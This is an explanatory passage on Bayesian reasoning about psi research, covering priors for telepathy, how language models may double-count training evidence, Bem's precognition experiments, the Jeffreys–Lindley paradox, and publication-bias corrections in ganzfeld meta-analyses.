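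If people could foresee random events, some of them should be getting rich. Bem's participants guessed the position of erotic pictures correctly 53.1% of the time. Wagenmakers and colleagues calculated how a gambler with that ability would do betting on red or black at French roulette. The wheel has 18 red numbers, 18 black ones and a zero on which both bets lose, so the gambler would win 0.531 × 36/37, or 51.7%, of the spins. Starting with €100 and betting €10 at a time, the gambler would have about a 51% chance of going broke, or (0.483/0.517)¹⁰, and would otherwise reach €1 million.

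They are wrong to call this a night out. At an average gain of 33 cents a spin, winning a million euros takes about three million spins, or nearly six years of non-stop play at one spin a minute. But the argument still holds, because a gambler who always staked about 3% of the money in hand would typically need only 17,000 spins, or under 300 hours.

Proponents also cannot say that the effect is too small to use. A roulette player needs to foresee the colour 51.4% of the time to break even. If 1,000 people could each foresee it 51% of the time, and their errors were independent, the majority would be right 73% of the time.

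Franklin and colleagues, who want more research on precognition, concede that nobody has found a repeatable method for winning consistently at games of chance. Williams suggests casinos are too distracting for psi. Josephson thinks the ability may be rare, and that bookmakers limit the bets of people who keep winning. Pinker replies that those people win through ordinary information, such as seeing a result seconds before the bookmaker does, and that financial markets don't restrict winners.

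Psi might exist and still not help gamblers, but each explanation for this rules out some versions of psi. If nine tenths of the probability someone gives to psi belongs to versions a gambler could use, casinos' profits nearly eliminate that share and leave the other tenth unchanged, so the prior falls about tenfold. It could fall a trillionfold this way only if almost all of the probability belonged to versions that would work at a roulette table.

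The argument is even weaker against the ganzfeld experiments. Telepathy wouldn't help at roulette, because no sender knows where the ball will land. It would help in poker, but a player can't sit through a ganzfeld session before each hand.

### Expert opinion

Cardeña cites five surveys, all published by 1984, in which 3% to 14% of scientists called psi impossible. In the survey that Bem cites, 34% of psychologists did. These numbers support Cardeña's remark that Reber and Alcock hold a minority view, but they don't give a prior, because someone who won't call psi impossible may still think the odds are a million to one against it. Cardeña also names several Nobel laureates who were open to psi, but grants that this doesn't make them right.

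A better survey would ask experts for a probability, but even that wouldn't be a true prior, because experts who have heard of the experiments will already have taken them into account.

Public belief is even weaker evidence. The Psychologist reports that half of a 2018 sample of Americans said they had felt in touch with someone far away. Coincidence and selective memory would produce many such experiences without telepathy, so these reports barely change the odds that telepathy is real.

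### Track records and the reference-class problem

Before seeing a test result, a doctor starts from how common the disease is among similar patients. A reader could likewise start from how often similar claims have turned out true. But a ganzfeld result is similar to more than one kind of claim. It is a published positive claim in the behavioural sciences, about 53% of which were real by SCORE's rough estimate, and it is also a psi claim, none of which mainstream science has accepted in about a century. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. A case belongs to many classes with different success rates, and nothing about the case settles which class to use. Narrower classes resemble the claim more closely but contain fewer examples.

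Counting the examples is a problem too. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance that the next case succeeds as

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

where s is the number of successes in n earlier cases, on the assumption that every success rate was equally likely at the outset. If parapsychology has made ten distinct claims and none has succeeded, the rule gives 1/12, or about 8%. If someone splits the same history into 500 claims, it gives 0.2%. People also choose their examples to suit their case, and Cardeña's are discoveries such as radioactivity that looked impossible and proved real.

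A record of n failed claims can't justify a prior much below 1 in n. Nobody has a list of 10²⁰ failed claims, so a prior of 10⁻²⁰ has to rest entirely on theory, and it can't be more certain than that theory.

### Why a range is better than a point

A defensible starting probability for telepathy in the ganzfeld is between about one in a million and one in a hundred. The lower end is the sceptic's floor calculated above, and the upper end takes into account a century without an accepted success. Both ends are judgements. Precognition should get a lower range because it conflicts with more of physics.

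A range shows the user how much the answer depends on the starting probability. Tressoldi and Storm's Bayes factor of 89.5, taken at face value, would raise the top of this range to 47% and the bottom to 0.009%. Reporting only one figure would hide that the model's choice of prior had largely determined the answer.

If later calculations need a single number, the model should average the probabilities, not their exponents. Giving equal weight to 10⁻² and 10⁻²⁰ produces a prior of 0.5%, whereas averaging the exponents would give 10⁻¹¹. Spreading belief evenly on a logarithmic scale from one in a million to one in a hundred gives an average of about 1 in 900. The highest probabilities contribute most to the average, so a small chance that the sceptics are badly wrong matters more than exactly how confident they are.

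### How a language model can count evidence twice

A prior is supposed to exclude the evidence being judged, but a language model's first impression of telepathy already reflects that evidence, because the model learned it from text that includes the ganzfeld papers, press coverage of Bem's experiments and articles debunking both.

Suppose that physics and everyday experience justify a prior of 1 in 1,000. A model reads the ganzfeld meta-analysis in training, applies its full Bayes factor of 89.5, and ends up at 8%. A user then asks it to estimate a prior and update on the evidence. The model offers 8% as its prior and finds the same meta-analysis in a search. It multiplies the odds by 89.5 again, which counts the same experiments twice and raises its estimate to 89%.

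Counting the same result twice can also favour the sceptics. The failed telephone test lowers the odds by a factor of 104, which takes a prior of 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 104,000. If a model's prior already reflected this result from training, applying it again would lower the probability to about 1 in 11 million.

Wagenmakers and colleagues warn of a related mistake, in which researchers find a hypothesis in their data and then test it on the same data. People also make the model's mistake when they form an opinion from the studies and call it a prior. But a person can sometimes remember what they thought before reading a paper, while a model can't, because training combines the physics textbooks and the psi studies in the same set of weights.

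The safest remedy is to base the prior on a written list of reasons that excludes psi experiments. The list can include conflict with physics and the evidence from casinos, but not the ganzfeld failures, because those will count later as evidence. Each reason should count only once, so a model that has lowered its prior because of the casino evidence shouldn't cite it again as a reason to doubt the result.

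A model can also treat its first impression as a posterior and update it only on studies published after its training data ended. This avoids counting older studies twice but makes the answer harder to check, because nobody can see how much weight those studies received.

As a rough test, a developer could ask the model how likely it is that an invented, unstudied ability exists, such as tasting what a stranger in another building is eating. If the model gives that ability a probability of 1 in 100,000 and telepathy 1 in 20, the gap suggests how much published studies have already raised its estimate for telepathy. The test is imperfect because the two abilities are similar, so the model's estimate for one will probably affect its estimate for the other.

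## Measuring how much one experiment shows

Once a model has a prior, it has to work out how much one experiment should change that prior. Bem's first precognition experiment is a good example because the design is simple and three teams of researchers calculated different Bayes factors from the same results.

### Bem's nine experiments

Bem recruited 100 Cornell students and told them they were taking a test for extrasensory perception. After three minutes of relaxation, each student did 36 trials on a computer. Two curtains appeared side by side, and the student clicked on the one that seemed to have a picture behind it. The curtain opened to show either a picture or a blank wall. The students thought the picture was already there, but the computer chose the picture and its side only after the click.

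Forty students had 12 trials with erotic pictures and sixty had 18, for a total of 1,560. The students chose the right curtain on 53.1% of the erotic trials and 49.8% of the others. Bem reports p = 0.01 for the erotic trials, which counts only luck in the predicted direction. Counting luck in both directions gives 0.014. *Raising the value of research studies in psychological science* (Kekecs, Palfi and colleagues, 2023) reports a much larger repeat of the experiment, in which the success rate was 49.89%.

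Even a believer in psi could explain the 53.1% in more than one way. Most computers produce random numbers with a formula that fixes the whole sequence in advance, so a participant might read it by clairvoyance. A hardware generator uses something like electronic noise and has no such sequence, but a participant might influence it by psychokinesis. Bem used both kinds and argues that only precognition fits all his positive results. He also ran three simulated experiments with the generators' output in place of participants' guesses, to check for patterns in that output, and the scores were between 49.5% and 50.4%.

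The other eight experiments mostly took a familiar psychological effect and reversed the order of events:

- **Avoiding unpleasant pictures (Experiment 2).** Participants chose between a picture and its mirror image. In 51.7% of trials they chose the one that spared them a subliminal flash of something nasty.
- **Priming (3 and 4).** They judged whether a picture was pleasant about 15 milliseconds faster when a word that flashed up afterwards matched it in tone.
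- **Habituation (5 and 6).** Of two unpleasant pictures, they slightly preferred the one that the computer would later flash repeatedly. With erotic pictures they slightly preferred the other one, as Bem had predicted.
- **Boredom (7).** Repeated exposure to dull pictures should have made people like them less beforehand. The result was not significant.
- **Recall (8 and 9).** They remembered slightly more of the words that they would go on to practise after the memory test.

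### Why a p-value doesn't measure the strength of evidence

Two results with the same p-value can differ greatly as evidence, because a p-value doesn't measure how well the rival hypothesis explains the data.

Suppose three experiments of different sizes each find a result 2.5 standard errors above chance (z = 2.5, p = 0.012), and the alternative to chance is an effect size of 0.25, which is what Bem found. With 100 participants, such an effect should produce a z of about 2.5, as observed, so the data favour it over chance by 23 to 1. With 400 participants, it should produce a z of about 5. The observed 2.5 is halfway between that and zero, so the data favour neither hypothesis. With 900 participants, it should produce a z of about 7.5, so the same result favours chance by about 12,000 to 1.

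### The most a result can show

A simple formula gives the largest Bayes factor that any result could have. Call the true excess over chance θ, the observed excess x, and its standard error σ, so that z = x/σ. In a reasonably large experiment, the probability of observing x is proportional to

exp[−(x − θ)² / 2σ²]

If only chance is at work, θ is 0 and this equals exp(−z²/2). The best-fitting alternative sets θ equal to x, which makes it 1. Dividing the second value by the first gives

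largest possible Bayes factor = exp(z²/2)

An alternative that allows many values of θ can't give a higher ratio, because its probability is a weighted average of numbers that are all 1 or less. Cousins (2013), in *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics*, derives the same ratio for particle physics, where the usual standard for a discovery is z = 5. At that level the bound is about 270,000 to 1. For two-sided p-values, it is only 6.8 to 1 at p = 0.05 and 28 to 1 at p = 0.01.

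The value of z for Bem's first experiment depends on the test. Bem gives 2.51 for a test that compares participants and 2.30 for one that counts trials. Walleczek, von Stillfried and colleagues (2025), in *Metascientific replication project with the advanced meta-experimental protocol*, put the result at 828 hits in 1,560 trials, which would make z 2.43. The bound is therefore between 14 to 1 and 23 to 1. A reader who started at 1 in 1,000 could reach at most 2.3%.

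Even that overstates the evidence, because somebody picks the best-fitting alternative after seeing the result, and nobody had predicted a hit rate of exactly 53.1%.

### How the Bayes factor depends on the effects one expects

A fairer alternative spreads its bets over a range of effect sizes. A common choice is a bell curve centred on chance with a standard deviation of τ, so that small effects are more likely than large ones. Under this alternative the observed result varies for two reasons, the spread of possible effects and the measurement error, so its variance is τ² + σ². Under chance its variance is just σ². Dividing one bell curve by the other at the observed value gives the Bayes factor in favour of an effect:

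BF = (1 + τ²/σ²)^(−1/2) × exp[(z²/2) × τ²/(τ² + σ²)]

The exponential part approaches the bound exp(z²/2) as τ grows. The part before it penalizes vague alternatives, because an alternative that allows huge effects puts most of its probability on results that didn't happen. Cousins notes that physicists and statisticians call this penalty the Ockham factor.

In Bem's first experiment, the standard error of the effect size was about 0.1. With τ = 0.01, the Bayes factor is 1.03, because effects that small are almost indistinguishable from chance. It rises to 3.4 at τ = 0.1, peaks at 5.6 around τ = 0.23, and falls to 2.3 at τ = 1. At τ = 10, the data favour chance by about 4 to 1. So the experiment favours no alternative of this shape by more than 5.6 to 1, well below the 23 to 1 that the bound allows.

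### The Jeffreys–Lindley paradox

Larger samples make σ smaller. If τ and z stay the same, the vagueness penalty grows roughly with the square root of the sample size, and eventually a "significant" result favours chance. Harold Jeffreys described the effect in 1939, and Dennis Lindley called it a paradox in 1957. *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox* (2013) shows more generally that, for almost any prior on the effect, the Bayes factor for chance grows without limit while the p-value stays the same.

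In one of three online repeats of Bem's experiment by Walleczek and colleagues, participants chose correctly in 49.65% of 127,000 erotic trials. This is slightly below chance (p = 0.013), and about as significant as Bem's result but in the opposite direction. The table applies the formula to both results, using three different spreads of hit rates around 50%.

| Spread of hit rates (τ) | Bem, 1,560 trials | Walleczek and colleagues, 127,000 trials |
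|---|---|---|
| 0.5 percentage points | 1.4 to 1 for an effect | 4.8 to 1 for an effect |
| 3.7 percentage points | 4.6 to 1 for an effect | 1.2 to 1 for chance |
| 12.9 percentage points | 1.8 to 1 for an effect | 4.1 to 1 for chance |

Someone who expected psi to shift hit rates by several points should count the larger study against it, because a deviation of 0.35 points is much closer to zero than to anything they expected. Someone who expected tiny effects should count it as mild evidence for one. (A still larger study by the same team didn't reproduce the deviation.)

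Statisticians still disagree about how to interpret this. *Objective Bayesian approach to the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox* (2020) removes the paradox by using priors that are indifferent to the sample size. In the formula above, this means fixing the ratio τ/σ instead of τ. But then the effect one expects from psi depends on how many people the researchers recruited, which is a strange assumption. Wijayatunga (2025), in *Resolving Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox*, attributes the paradox to testing an exact value when the real question is whether the effect is bigger than some negligible range.

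For psi, a hit rate of exactly 50% is a serious hypothesis, since known physics offers no way for a guess to match a later random choice except by chance. Cousins makes a similar point about particle physicists, who often believe their null hypotheses to a far greater precision than they can measure. But a small fault in an experiment can also shift the hit rate. With 127,000 trials, a fault that cost participants one hit in every 300 trials would produce a significant result. Walleczek and colleagues looked for such faults by having a random number generator make the guesses, and found no deviation. This makes a software fault less likely, but it can't rule out bad luck.

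### The dispute over Bem's data

Wagenmakers and colleagues reanalysed Bem's results with a default test, because they didn't feel qualified to say how large psi effects should be. For the alternative it uses a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very thick tails. They judged each experiment separately and found substantial evidence for precognition in only one of ten tests, substantial evidence for chance in three, and very little either way in the other six. ("Substantial" here means a Bayes factor of 3 to 10.)

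Bem and colleagues replied that this alternative was far too wide. It puts a 57% probability on effect sizes of 0.8 or more in either direction, and 6% on effect sizes above 10. In the first experiment, an effect of 0.8 would mean a hit rate of roughly 60%, and an effect of 10 would mean one of about 96%. Effects in psychology are typically 0.2 to 0.3. Bem and colleagues instead used a bell curve that puts 90% of its probability on effects between −0.5 and 0.5, which makes τ about 0.30. For the first experiment, the formula gives 5.4, close to the 4.94 they report.

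| Experiment | p (both directions) | Bayes factor for psi, Bem and colleagues | Bayes factor for psi, Cauchy default |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Erotic pictures | 0.014 | 4.94 | 1.64 |
| 2. Avoidance | 0.018 | 3.45 | 1.05 |
| 3. Priming | 0.014 | 5.35 | 1.82 |
| 4. Priming | 0.028 | 1.76 | 0.58 |
| 5. Habituation | 0.028 | 2.74 | 0.88 |
| 6. Habituation | 0.018 | 3.78 | 1.10 |
| 7. Boredom | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
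| 8. Recall | 0.058 | 1.62 | 0.47 |
| 9. Recall | 0.004 | 10.12 | 5.88 |
| All nine, multiplied | | 13,669 | 0.632 |

In a typical row the two columns differ by a factor of about three, a modest disagreement. But nine threes multiplied together make nearly 20,000, so the totals look as if they came from different data. Bem and colleagues calculated both totals, and Wagenmakers and colleagues never multiplied their Bayes factors together.

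Bem and colleagues are right that the default prior was too wide for psi. They blame the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox and quote a textbook's warning that "if you pick a stupid prior, you can get a stupid posterior". But they chose their own prior after the results were out, and its spread of 0.30 gives nearly the highest Bayes factor that any bell curve centred on chance can get from the first experiment. They based it partly on earlier psi studies, whose effects may be inflated. *Bayesian inference for psychology. Part I* presents the episode as a subtle case of "B-hacking", the Bayesian counterpart of fishing for a low p-value.

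Jeffrey Rouder and Richard Morey, who also analysed the data in 2011, objected to the multiplication. Multiplying is correct only if each experiment has its own effect size, unrelated to the others. If the experiments share one effect size, the first narrows down what it could be, and the second should be judged against that narrower range, but multiplying means judging every experiment against the original range.

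The difference can be large enough to reverse the conclusion. If four experiments with 100 participants each find an effect size of 0.2, and the alternative has τ = 1, each experiment alone favours chance by about 1.4 to 1, and multiplying the four ratios gives 3.7 to 1 for chance. Treated as a single experiment with 400 participants, the same data favour an effect by 146 to 1.

Rouder and Morey assumed a shared effect size and counted only effects in the predicted direction. They kept a wide Cauchy curve but split the evidence by type of picture or word. They left out Experiments 5 to 7 because they weren't convinced anyone could predict the direction of those results. Their Bayes factors for precognition were 1.57 for erotic material, 3.23 for neutral material and about 40 for non-erotic emotional material.

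If precognition is a single ability, assuming one shared effect size is better than assuming nine unrelated ones, but nobody knows whether it is. Quoting only the 40 would also be misleading, since it is the highest of three results.

### Choices to make and report

A model that turns a paper's statistics into a Bayes factor has to make several choices, and each can change the answer. It should state them along with the result:

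1. **Which result to use.** The model should use the test that the researchers planned, and note any others. For Bem's first experiment the choice of test alone moves the bound from 14 to 23.
2. **What counts as chance.** This can be exactly 50% or a narrow range around it. In very large samples the range is safer, because tiny faults become detectable.
3. **How large an effect to expect, and in what units.** Walleczek and colleagues took over a version of Bem and colleagues' alternative that works with hit rates. In it, an effect size of 0.5 became a hit rate of 71%, whereas in Bem's first experiment the same effect size would be about 56%. The two versions share a name, but one is more than three times as wide as the other.
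4. **Whether to count both directions.** Counting only hit rates above chance nearly doubles the Bayes factor for Bem's first experiment. Near-doublings like this across nine experiments are how a total of 13,669 can become the roughly 5 million implied by Bem and colleagues' one-sided calculation.
5. **Which way up the ratio is.** Wagenmakers and colleagues report 0.61 for the first experiment and Bem and colleagues report 1.64 for the same analysis. The first number is the Bayes factor for chance and the second is the Bayes factor for psi. A model that copies a number without checking can reverse the evidence.
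6. **How to combine several experiments.** The model should say whether it assumes one shared effect size or a separate one for each experiment.

When experts disagree about the alternative hypothesis, a range is more honest than a single figure. For Bem's first experiment, a model could report that the data are about 2 to 5 times as likely if there is an effect as if there is none, and at most 23 times as likely on any assumption about the effect. The 2-to-5 range would raise a prior probability of 0.1% to between 0.2% and 0.5%, provided that Bem ran and reported the experiment without bias.

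## Allowing for studies that were never published

The Bayes factors for Bem's first experiment apply only if readers would have heard of the result however it came out. Many experiments don't meet this condition, because researchers who find nothing often don't write the study up, and journals may reject it if they do. If 20 teams test an effect that doesn't exist, on average one of them will get p < 0.05 by luck. If only that team publishes, readers see one success and no failures. The psychologist Robert Rosenthal called this the file-drawer problem in 1979 and offered a way to calculate how many unpublished null results it would take to make the combined result of all the studies no longer statistically significant.

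### Rosenthal's fail-safe N

A simple way to combine k studies is to add up their Z scores and divide by √k. The combined result is significant at the one-sided 5% level if it exceeds 1.645. Now suppose that N more studies lie in file drawers and that their Z scores average zero. Adding them leaves the sum unchanged but raises the divisor to √(k + N). The N that brings the combined result down to 1.645 is

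fail-safe N = (ΣZ)² / 2.706 − k

where 2.706 is 1.645 squared.

Suppose ten studies each have Z = 1. None is significant alone, but their combined Z is 10/√10, or 3.16, which luck would produce less than one time in a thousand. The fail-safe N is 100/2.706 − 10, or 27, so it seems that researchers would have to be hiding nearly three failures for every study they published.

The astrophysicist Jeffrey Scargle objected in 2000 that assuming the hidden studies average zero contradicts the suspicion being tested. If the effect doesn't exist, all the studies together average about zero, so when researchers publish the high scores and keep back the rest, the rest must average less than zero. If they publish every study with a Z of at least 1, for example, the hidden ones will average about −0.29. Ten hidden studies averaging −0.3 are enough to make the result above no longer significant, since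 the sum falls from 10 to 7 and 7/√20 is 1.57.

The formula also gives every study the same weight, whatever its size. A pilot that someone abandoned after ten bad sessions counts as much as an experiment with 100 participants, and abandoned pilots are much easier to accumulate.

### The ganzfeld dispute from 1985 to 2024

Ganzfeld meta-analyses mostly use the standardised effect size from the telephone example, Z divided by the square root of the number of trials. With four options to choose from, an effect size of 0.10 corresponds to a hit rate of about 29%.

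Honorton's 1985 analysis covered 28 studies with a combined hit rate of 38%, and 23 of the 28 scored above chance. Hyman disputed the quality of the experiments and how Honorton handled them. But in their joint communiqué of 1986, the two agreed that the overall effect "cannot reasonably be explained by selective reporting or multiple analysis" (quoted in Storm, Tressoldi and Di Risio, 2010, *Meta-Analysis of Free-Response Studies, 1992–2008*). They still disagreed about whether the effect was evidence for psi. A critic can consistently accept that unpublished studies don't explain a result and still think a hidden flaw might.

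The communiqué also set standards for future experiments. In 1994, Bem and Honorton reported ten computer-controlled studies that followed these standards, with a hit rate of 32.2%. They left out an eleventh, very successful study because its method wasn't comparable. In 1999, Milton and Wiseman pooled 30 later studies and got an effect size of 0.013, which is practically zero (p = 0.24).

Proponents answered in 2001 with two new analyses. Lance Storm and Suitbert Ertel merged the 1994 and 1999 collections, which gave 40 studies and an effect size of 0.05. Adding Honorton's 28 studies and 11 other early ones raised the effect size to 0.138. Bem and two colleagues added ten new studies to Milton and Wiseman's 30 and sorted them by how closely they followed the standard procedure. The hit rate was 31% in the 29 standard studies and 24% in the nine non-standard ones.

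Storm and colleagues analyzed 29 ganzfeld studies from 1997 to 2008, which had 483 hits in 1,498 trials (32.2%) and an average effect size of 0.142. They calculated a fail-safe N of 293, meaning it would take 293 unpublished studies with an average z-score of zero to make the combined result statistically nonsignificant. If the unpublished studies had an average z-score of −0.3, 50 would be enough.

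They also tried a stricter method that counts how many studies were significant and ignores the size of the scores. Nine of their studies were significant, which would still be more than luck predicts if there were 95 studies in total. They conclude that 86 failures could be missing, but 20 of those are the non-significant studies already in their collection, so only 66 could be hidden. The same mistake matters more for their 16 studies of telepathy and clairvoyance in dreams, hypnosis and meditation. There the method allows a total of 16 studies, so even one hidden failure would be too many.

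Even 50 unpublished studies would be a lot for a small field where a typical experiment has about 50 sessions of an hour or more each. Unpublished studies alone therefore don't easily explain the 2010 result, unless most of them were small, abandoned pilots.

Hyman replied in the same journal that pooling old studies can't replace an effect that independent laboratories can reproduce. Rouder and Morey, who had earlier reanalysed Bem's experiments, published a comment with a colleague in 2013. They found that Storm and colleagues' full data favoured psi by about 6 billion to 1, but that studies that randomised targets by hand had larger effects than studies that used a computer. When they dropped the hand-randomised studies and added some that the meta-analysis had omitted, the figure fell to at most 330 to 1. They found even that unpersuasive, because psi has no plausible mechanism and some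 failed replications were almost certainly missing. Storm and colleagues objected that the comment had mixed different kinds of study.

Tressoldi and Storm quote the 330 as the Bayes factor for the original data, which leaves out both the 6 billion and the reason it fell. Their meta-analysis covers 78 studies from 1974 to 2020, with 113 separate results from 46 principal investigators. It is a registered report, so referees approved the analysis plan in advance. The latest version, from May 2024, gives an average effect size of 0.074, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.12.

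| Meta-analysis | Studies | Hit rate | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honorton, 1985 | 28 | 38% | about 0.30 |
| Bem and Honorton, 1994 | 10 | 32.2% | about 0.17 |
| Milton and Wiseman, 1999 | 30 | 27.3% | 0.013 |
| Storm and Ertel, 2001 | 79 | – | 0.138 |
| Storm and colleagues, 2010 | 29 | 32.2% | 0.142 |
| Tressoldi and Storm, 2024 | 78 | about 28% | 0.074 |

Figures marked "about" are conversions between hit rate and effect size. The most complete collection gives about half the effect of the 2010 collection. A model that quotes "a 32% hit rate" is giving the result for only a subset of the studies.

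### How inclusion rules change the answer

Analysts can get quite different numbers from the same data. The combined result of Milton and Wiseman's 30 studies is not significant if each study counts equally. Jessica Utts, a statistician sympathetic to psi research, pooled the trials instead and found 327 hits in 1,198 trials, which is significant (p = 0.036).

Removing outliers can even reverse the sign of an average effect. In 21 studies that Storm and colleagues analyzed, people tried to identify a target in an ordinary waking state, and the average effect was 0.102, which was significant. Without the seven studies that had extreme scores, the other 14 averaged −0.029. Storm and colleagues had predicted that ganzfeld studies would have better results than ordinary waking studies, and the difference was significant once those seven were excluded.

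The average effect also depends on how effect size is defined. In the February 2023 version of their paper, Tressoldi and Storm divided Z by the square root of the number of participants, not trials, and got an average of 0.099. Michel-Ange Amorim, who refereed that version, showed in his *Review of “Stage 2 Registered Report”* (2024) that this inflates positive results whenever people do several trials each, as they did in 17 studies. In one experiment from 1976, six participants did 60 trials and scored 27 hits, for a Z of 3.43. Dividing by √6 gives an effect size of 1.40, compared with 0.44 when dividing by √60.

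The latest version corrects this but is misleading in another way. It says the average effect corresponds to 6.8 percentage points above chance, but an effect size of 0.074 corresponds to about 3 points. The 6.8 figure matches the simple average in its table of descriptive statistics, which counts a study with four trials as much as one with 138.

For *Optimising methodological practices within psychology*, a doctoral thesis on ganzfeld research, Pooley (2024) collected telepathy studies from 1988 onwards. Several articles then accused one experimenter, Alejandro Parra, of fraud and plagiarism, and she dropped his five results. One of his studies, with 57 hits in 138 trials, is the largest in Tressoldi and Storm's collection and the highest-scoring of the 29 from 2010. The accusations don't prove that its data are false, but leaving out this one study lowers the 2010 fail-safe N from 293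 to about 206.

Each of these choices is defensible, but analysts make them when they already know how the studies came out. In a 1999 email debate about Milton and Wiseman's result, a researcher quoted by Pooley warned that new criteria could look like an attempt to save an unwelcome result by "post-hoc hacking about in the data". Bem and his two colleagues had the studies rated by people who saw only the method sections, which prevents the results from biasing the ratings but not the decision about what to rate.

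An agent reading a meta-analysis should look for the results under other rules for including studies, and especially for any study whose removal changes the conclusion. If it can get the data, it should run those analyses itself.

### The 90 experiments on precognition

Bem and three co-authors collected 90 experiments with 12,406 participants from 33 laboratories in 14 countries. Ten were Bem's own, 69 were attempts by others to repeat them, and 11 tested precognition in other ways. The average effect size was 0.09, and the Bayes factor was 5.1 billion to 1 in favour of an effect. For the 69 independent replications alone, the effect size was 0.06 and the Bayes factor was 3,853.

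The meta-analysts tried hard to find unpublished experiments, including by writing to researchers who had asked for Bem's materials, and they included many. The 35 peer-reviewed replications and the 34 others had the same average effect, 0.06. Tressoldi and Storm similarly compare journal articles with conference papers, which averaged 0.076 and 0.073, and take the similarity as a sign that no studies went unreported. But both comparisons cover only studies that somebody wrote up or at least answered an email about, so they can't show how any unreported experiments came out.

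Bem's co-authors concede Scargle's point about Rosenthal's formula, which gives them a figure above 1,000. They prefer a version that calculates how many unpublished studies would shrink the average effect to 0.01. They get 544 by assuming that the unpublished studies have an average effect of 0.001. If that average were −0.05, about 82 studies would be enough.

The average also combines experiments that called for quick responses, which had an average effect of 0.11, with those that gave people time to think, which averaged 0.03, a result that is not significant. This division was made after the data had been seen. The slower group includes a large set of online sessions run by a sceptical team, with an effect of −0.02.

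### How correction methods work and when they fail

With newer methods, researchers check the published studies for signs that others are missing and estimate what the average result would be without that bias, rather than calculating how many studies could be missing.

**Trim-and-fill** starts from a funnel plot, a graph of each study's effect against its precision. Small studies scatter widely and large ones narrowly, so the points should form a symmetrical funnel. If small studies with low effects are missing, one side has a gap. The method removes the most extreme small studies from the full side and finds the new centre. It then restores the removed studies and adds a mirror image of each on the empty side. In Bem's collection, the method added eight imputed studies and lowered the effect from 0.09 to 0.07. It assumes that researchers hide the studies with the lowest effects, but journals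 and researchers usually select results by significance, and then the method tends to correct too little.

**Regression methods** fit a line to the effects and their standard errors, then estimate the effect from the line's value at a standard error of zero, which represents an infinitely large study. Suppose studies with a standard error of 0.2 average an effect of 0.25, and studies with a standard error of 0.1 average 0.12. The line through both points reaches −0.01 at zero, so the excess in smaller studies accounts for the whole effect. One such method, the precision-effect test, gave an estimate of 0.01 for Bem's collection, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.05.

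These methods fail when small studies have larger effects for a reason other than missing studies, such as better-chosen participants. In the ganzfeld data, part of the link between effect size and standard error comes from how the standard error is calculated. Tressoldi and Storm use each study's observed hit rate, so a study of 40 trials with 16 hits gets a standard error of 0.18, and one with 7 hits gets 0.13. Studies with high scores therefore look less precise than studies of the same size with low scores, which tilts the fitted line even if no studies are missing. The result can also depend on very few studies. Pooley found a significant asymmetry in 41 telepathy studies (p = 0.04), which disappeared when she removed three of them (p = 0.87).

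The same ambiguity was central to a long argument over experiments in which people try to influence random number generators, devices that produce random ones and zeros. Holger Bösch, Fiona Steinkamp and Emil Boller pooled 380 of these experiments in 2006 and found a tiny but significant overall effect. Small studies had much larger effects than big ones, and a simulation showed that selective publication could produce the whole pattern. Dean Radin and three colleagues replied that the analysis wrongly assumed that effect size doesn't depend on sample size.

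They meant that psi might raise an experiment's score by the same Z however many bits it collects. With Z = 1, an experiment with 100 bits would score 55% and one with a million bits 50.05%. This hypothesis is coherent, but selective publication would produce the same decline in published scores as experiments get larger, so the decline can't count in its favour. The hypothesis would predict success in a large preregistered experiment, whereas selective publication would predict no effect.

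**P-curve** uses only the significant results. If there is no effect, p-values between 0 and 0.01 are as common as those between 0.04 and 0.05. A real effect produces more of the very small ones. Seventeen of Bem's 90 experiments were significant, and their p-values were skewed towards small values (p = 0.024). A stricter version of the test, designed for cases where researchers have pushed their p-values well below 0.05, was inconclusive.

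P-curve also estimated the true effect at 0.20, more than double the plain average. That estimate is hard to believe, because an effect of 0.20 should be significant about half the time in an experiment with 100 participants, but only 19% of the experiments were significant. The 73 failures are in the collection, so unpublished studies can't explain them. P-curve can overestimate badly when true effects differ between studies. It also can't distinguish psi from a hidden flaw such as sensory leakage, which would produce very small p-values too.

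**Selection models** estimate how much more likely significant studies were to be published and adjust the weights to match. Lewis, Mathur and colleagues (2022) explain the logic in *The puzzling relationship between multi-laboratory replications and meta-analyses of the published literature*. If significant studies were five times as likely to be published, each non-significant one must count five times. Suppose four significant studies have an average effect of 0.40 and six non-significant ones average 0.05. The plain average is 0.19. Counting each non-significant study five times lowers it to (4 × 0.40 + 30 × 0.05)/34, or 0.09. In the worst case, where non-significant studies are almost never published, only those six count and the average is 0.05.

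Such models fail when selection depends on something other than significance, or when researchers reanalyse failures until they become successes instead of hiding them. Estimating the strength of the selection also takes a fair number of both successes and failures. The worst-case version avoids that estimate, but it excludes the successes even if nobody has hidden anything.

| Method | 90 precognition experiments | Ganzfeld, 2024 version |
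|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.09 | 0.074 |
| Trim-and-fill | 0.07 | – |
| Precision-effect test | 0.01 | – |
| P-curve | 0.20 | – |
| P-uniform* (a relative of p-curve) | – | 0.12 |
| Three-parameter selection model | – | 0.15 |
| Robust Bayesian meta-analysis | – | 0.074 |

For precognition, the corrected estimates range from nearly zero to twice the original. Bem and his co-authors report that eight of nine checks support them, but the checks aren't independent, because they use the same 90 experiments and several share assumptions. For the ganzfeld, the correction methods probably don't work well because the results vary too much from study to study. Two of the corrections raised the estimate, which, taken literally, would mean that the literature contains too many failures.

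### Checking the corrections against large replications

The best way to test a correction for unpublished studies is to compare the corrected estimate with one that doesn't depend on which studies were published. *Comparing Meta-Analyses and Pre-Registered Multiple Labs Replication Projects*, by Kvarven, Strømland and Johannesson, covers 15 psychological effects that had both a meta-analysis and a large replication by many laboratories. On average, the effects in the meta-analyses were about three times as large as those in the replications. Several bias corrections narrowed the gap, but the corrected estimates were still considerably larger than the replication estimates.

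Lewis and colleagues reanalysed the same data and defended meta-analysis in part. Effects that looked large in the meta-analyses also tended to be large in the replications (a correlation of 0.72). They ran the worst-case selection model on 13 of the 15 meta-analyses, and the estimate was still higher than the replication's in eight of them. So publication bias of this kind can't explain the whole gap. They suspect that some of the gap comes from real differences in materials and participants.

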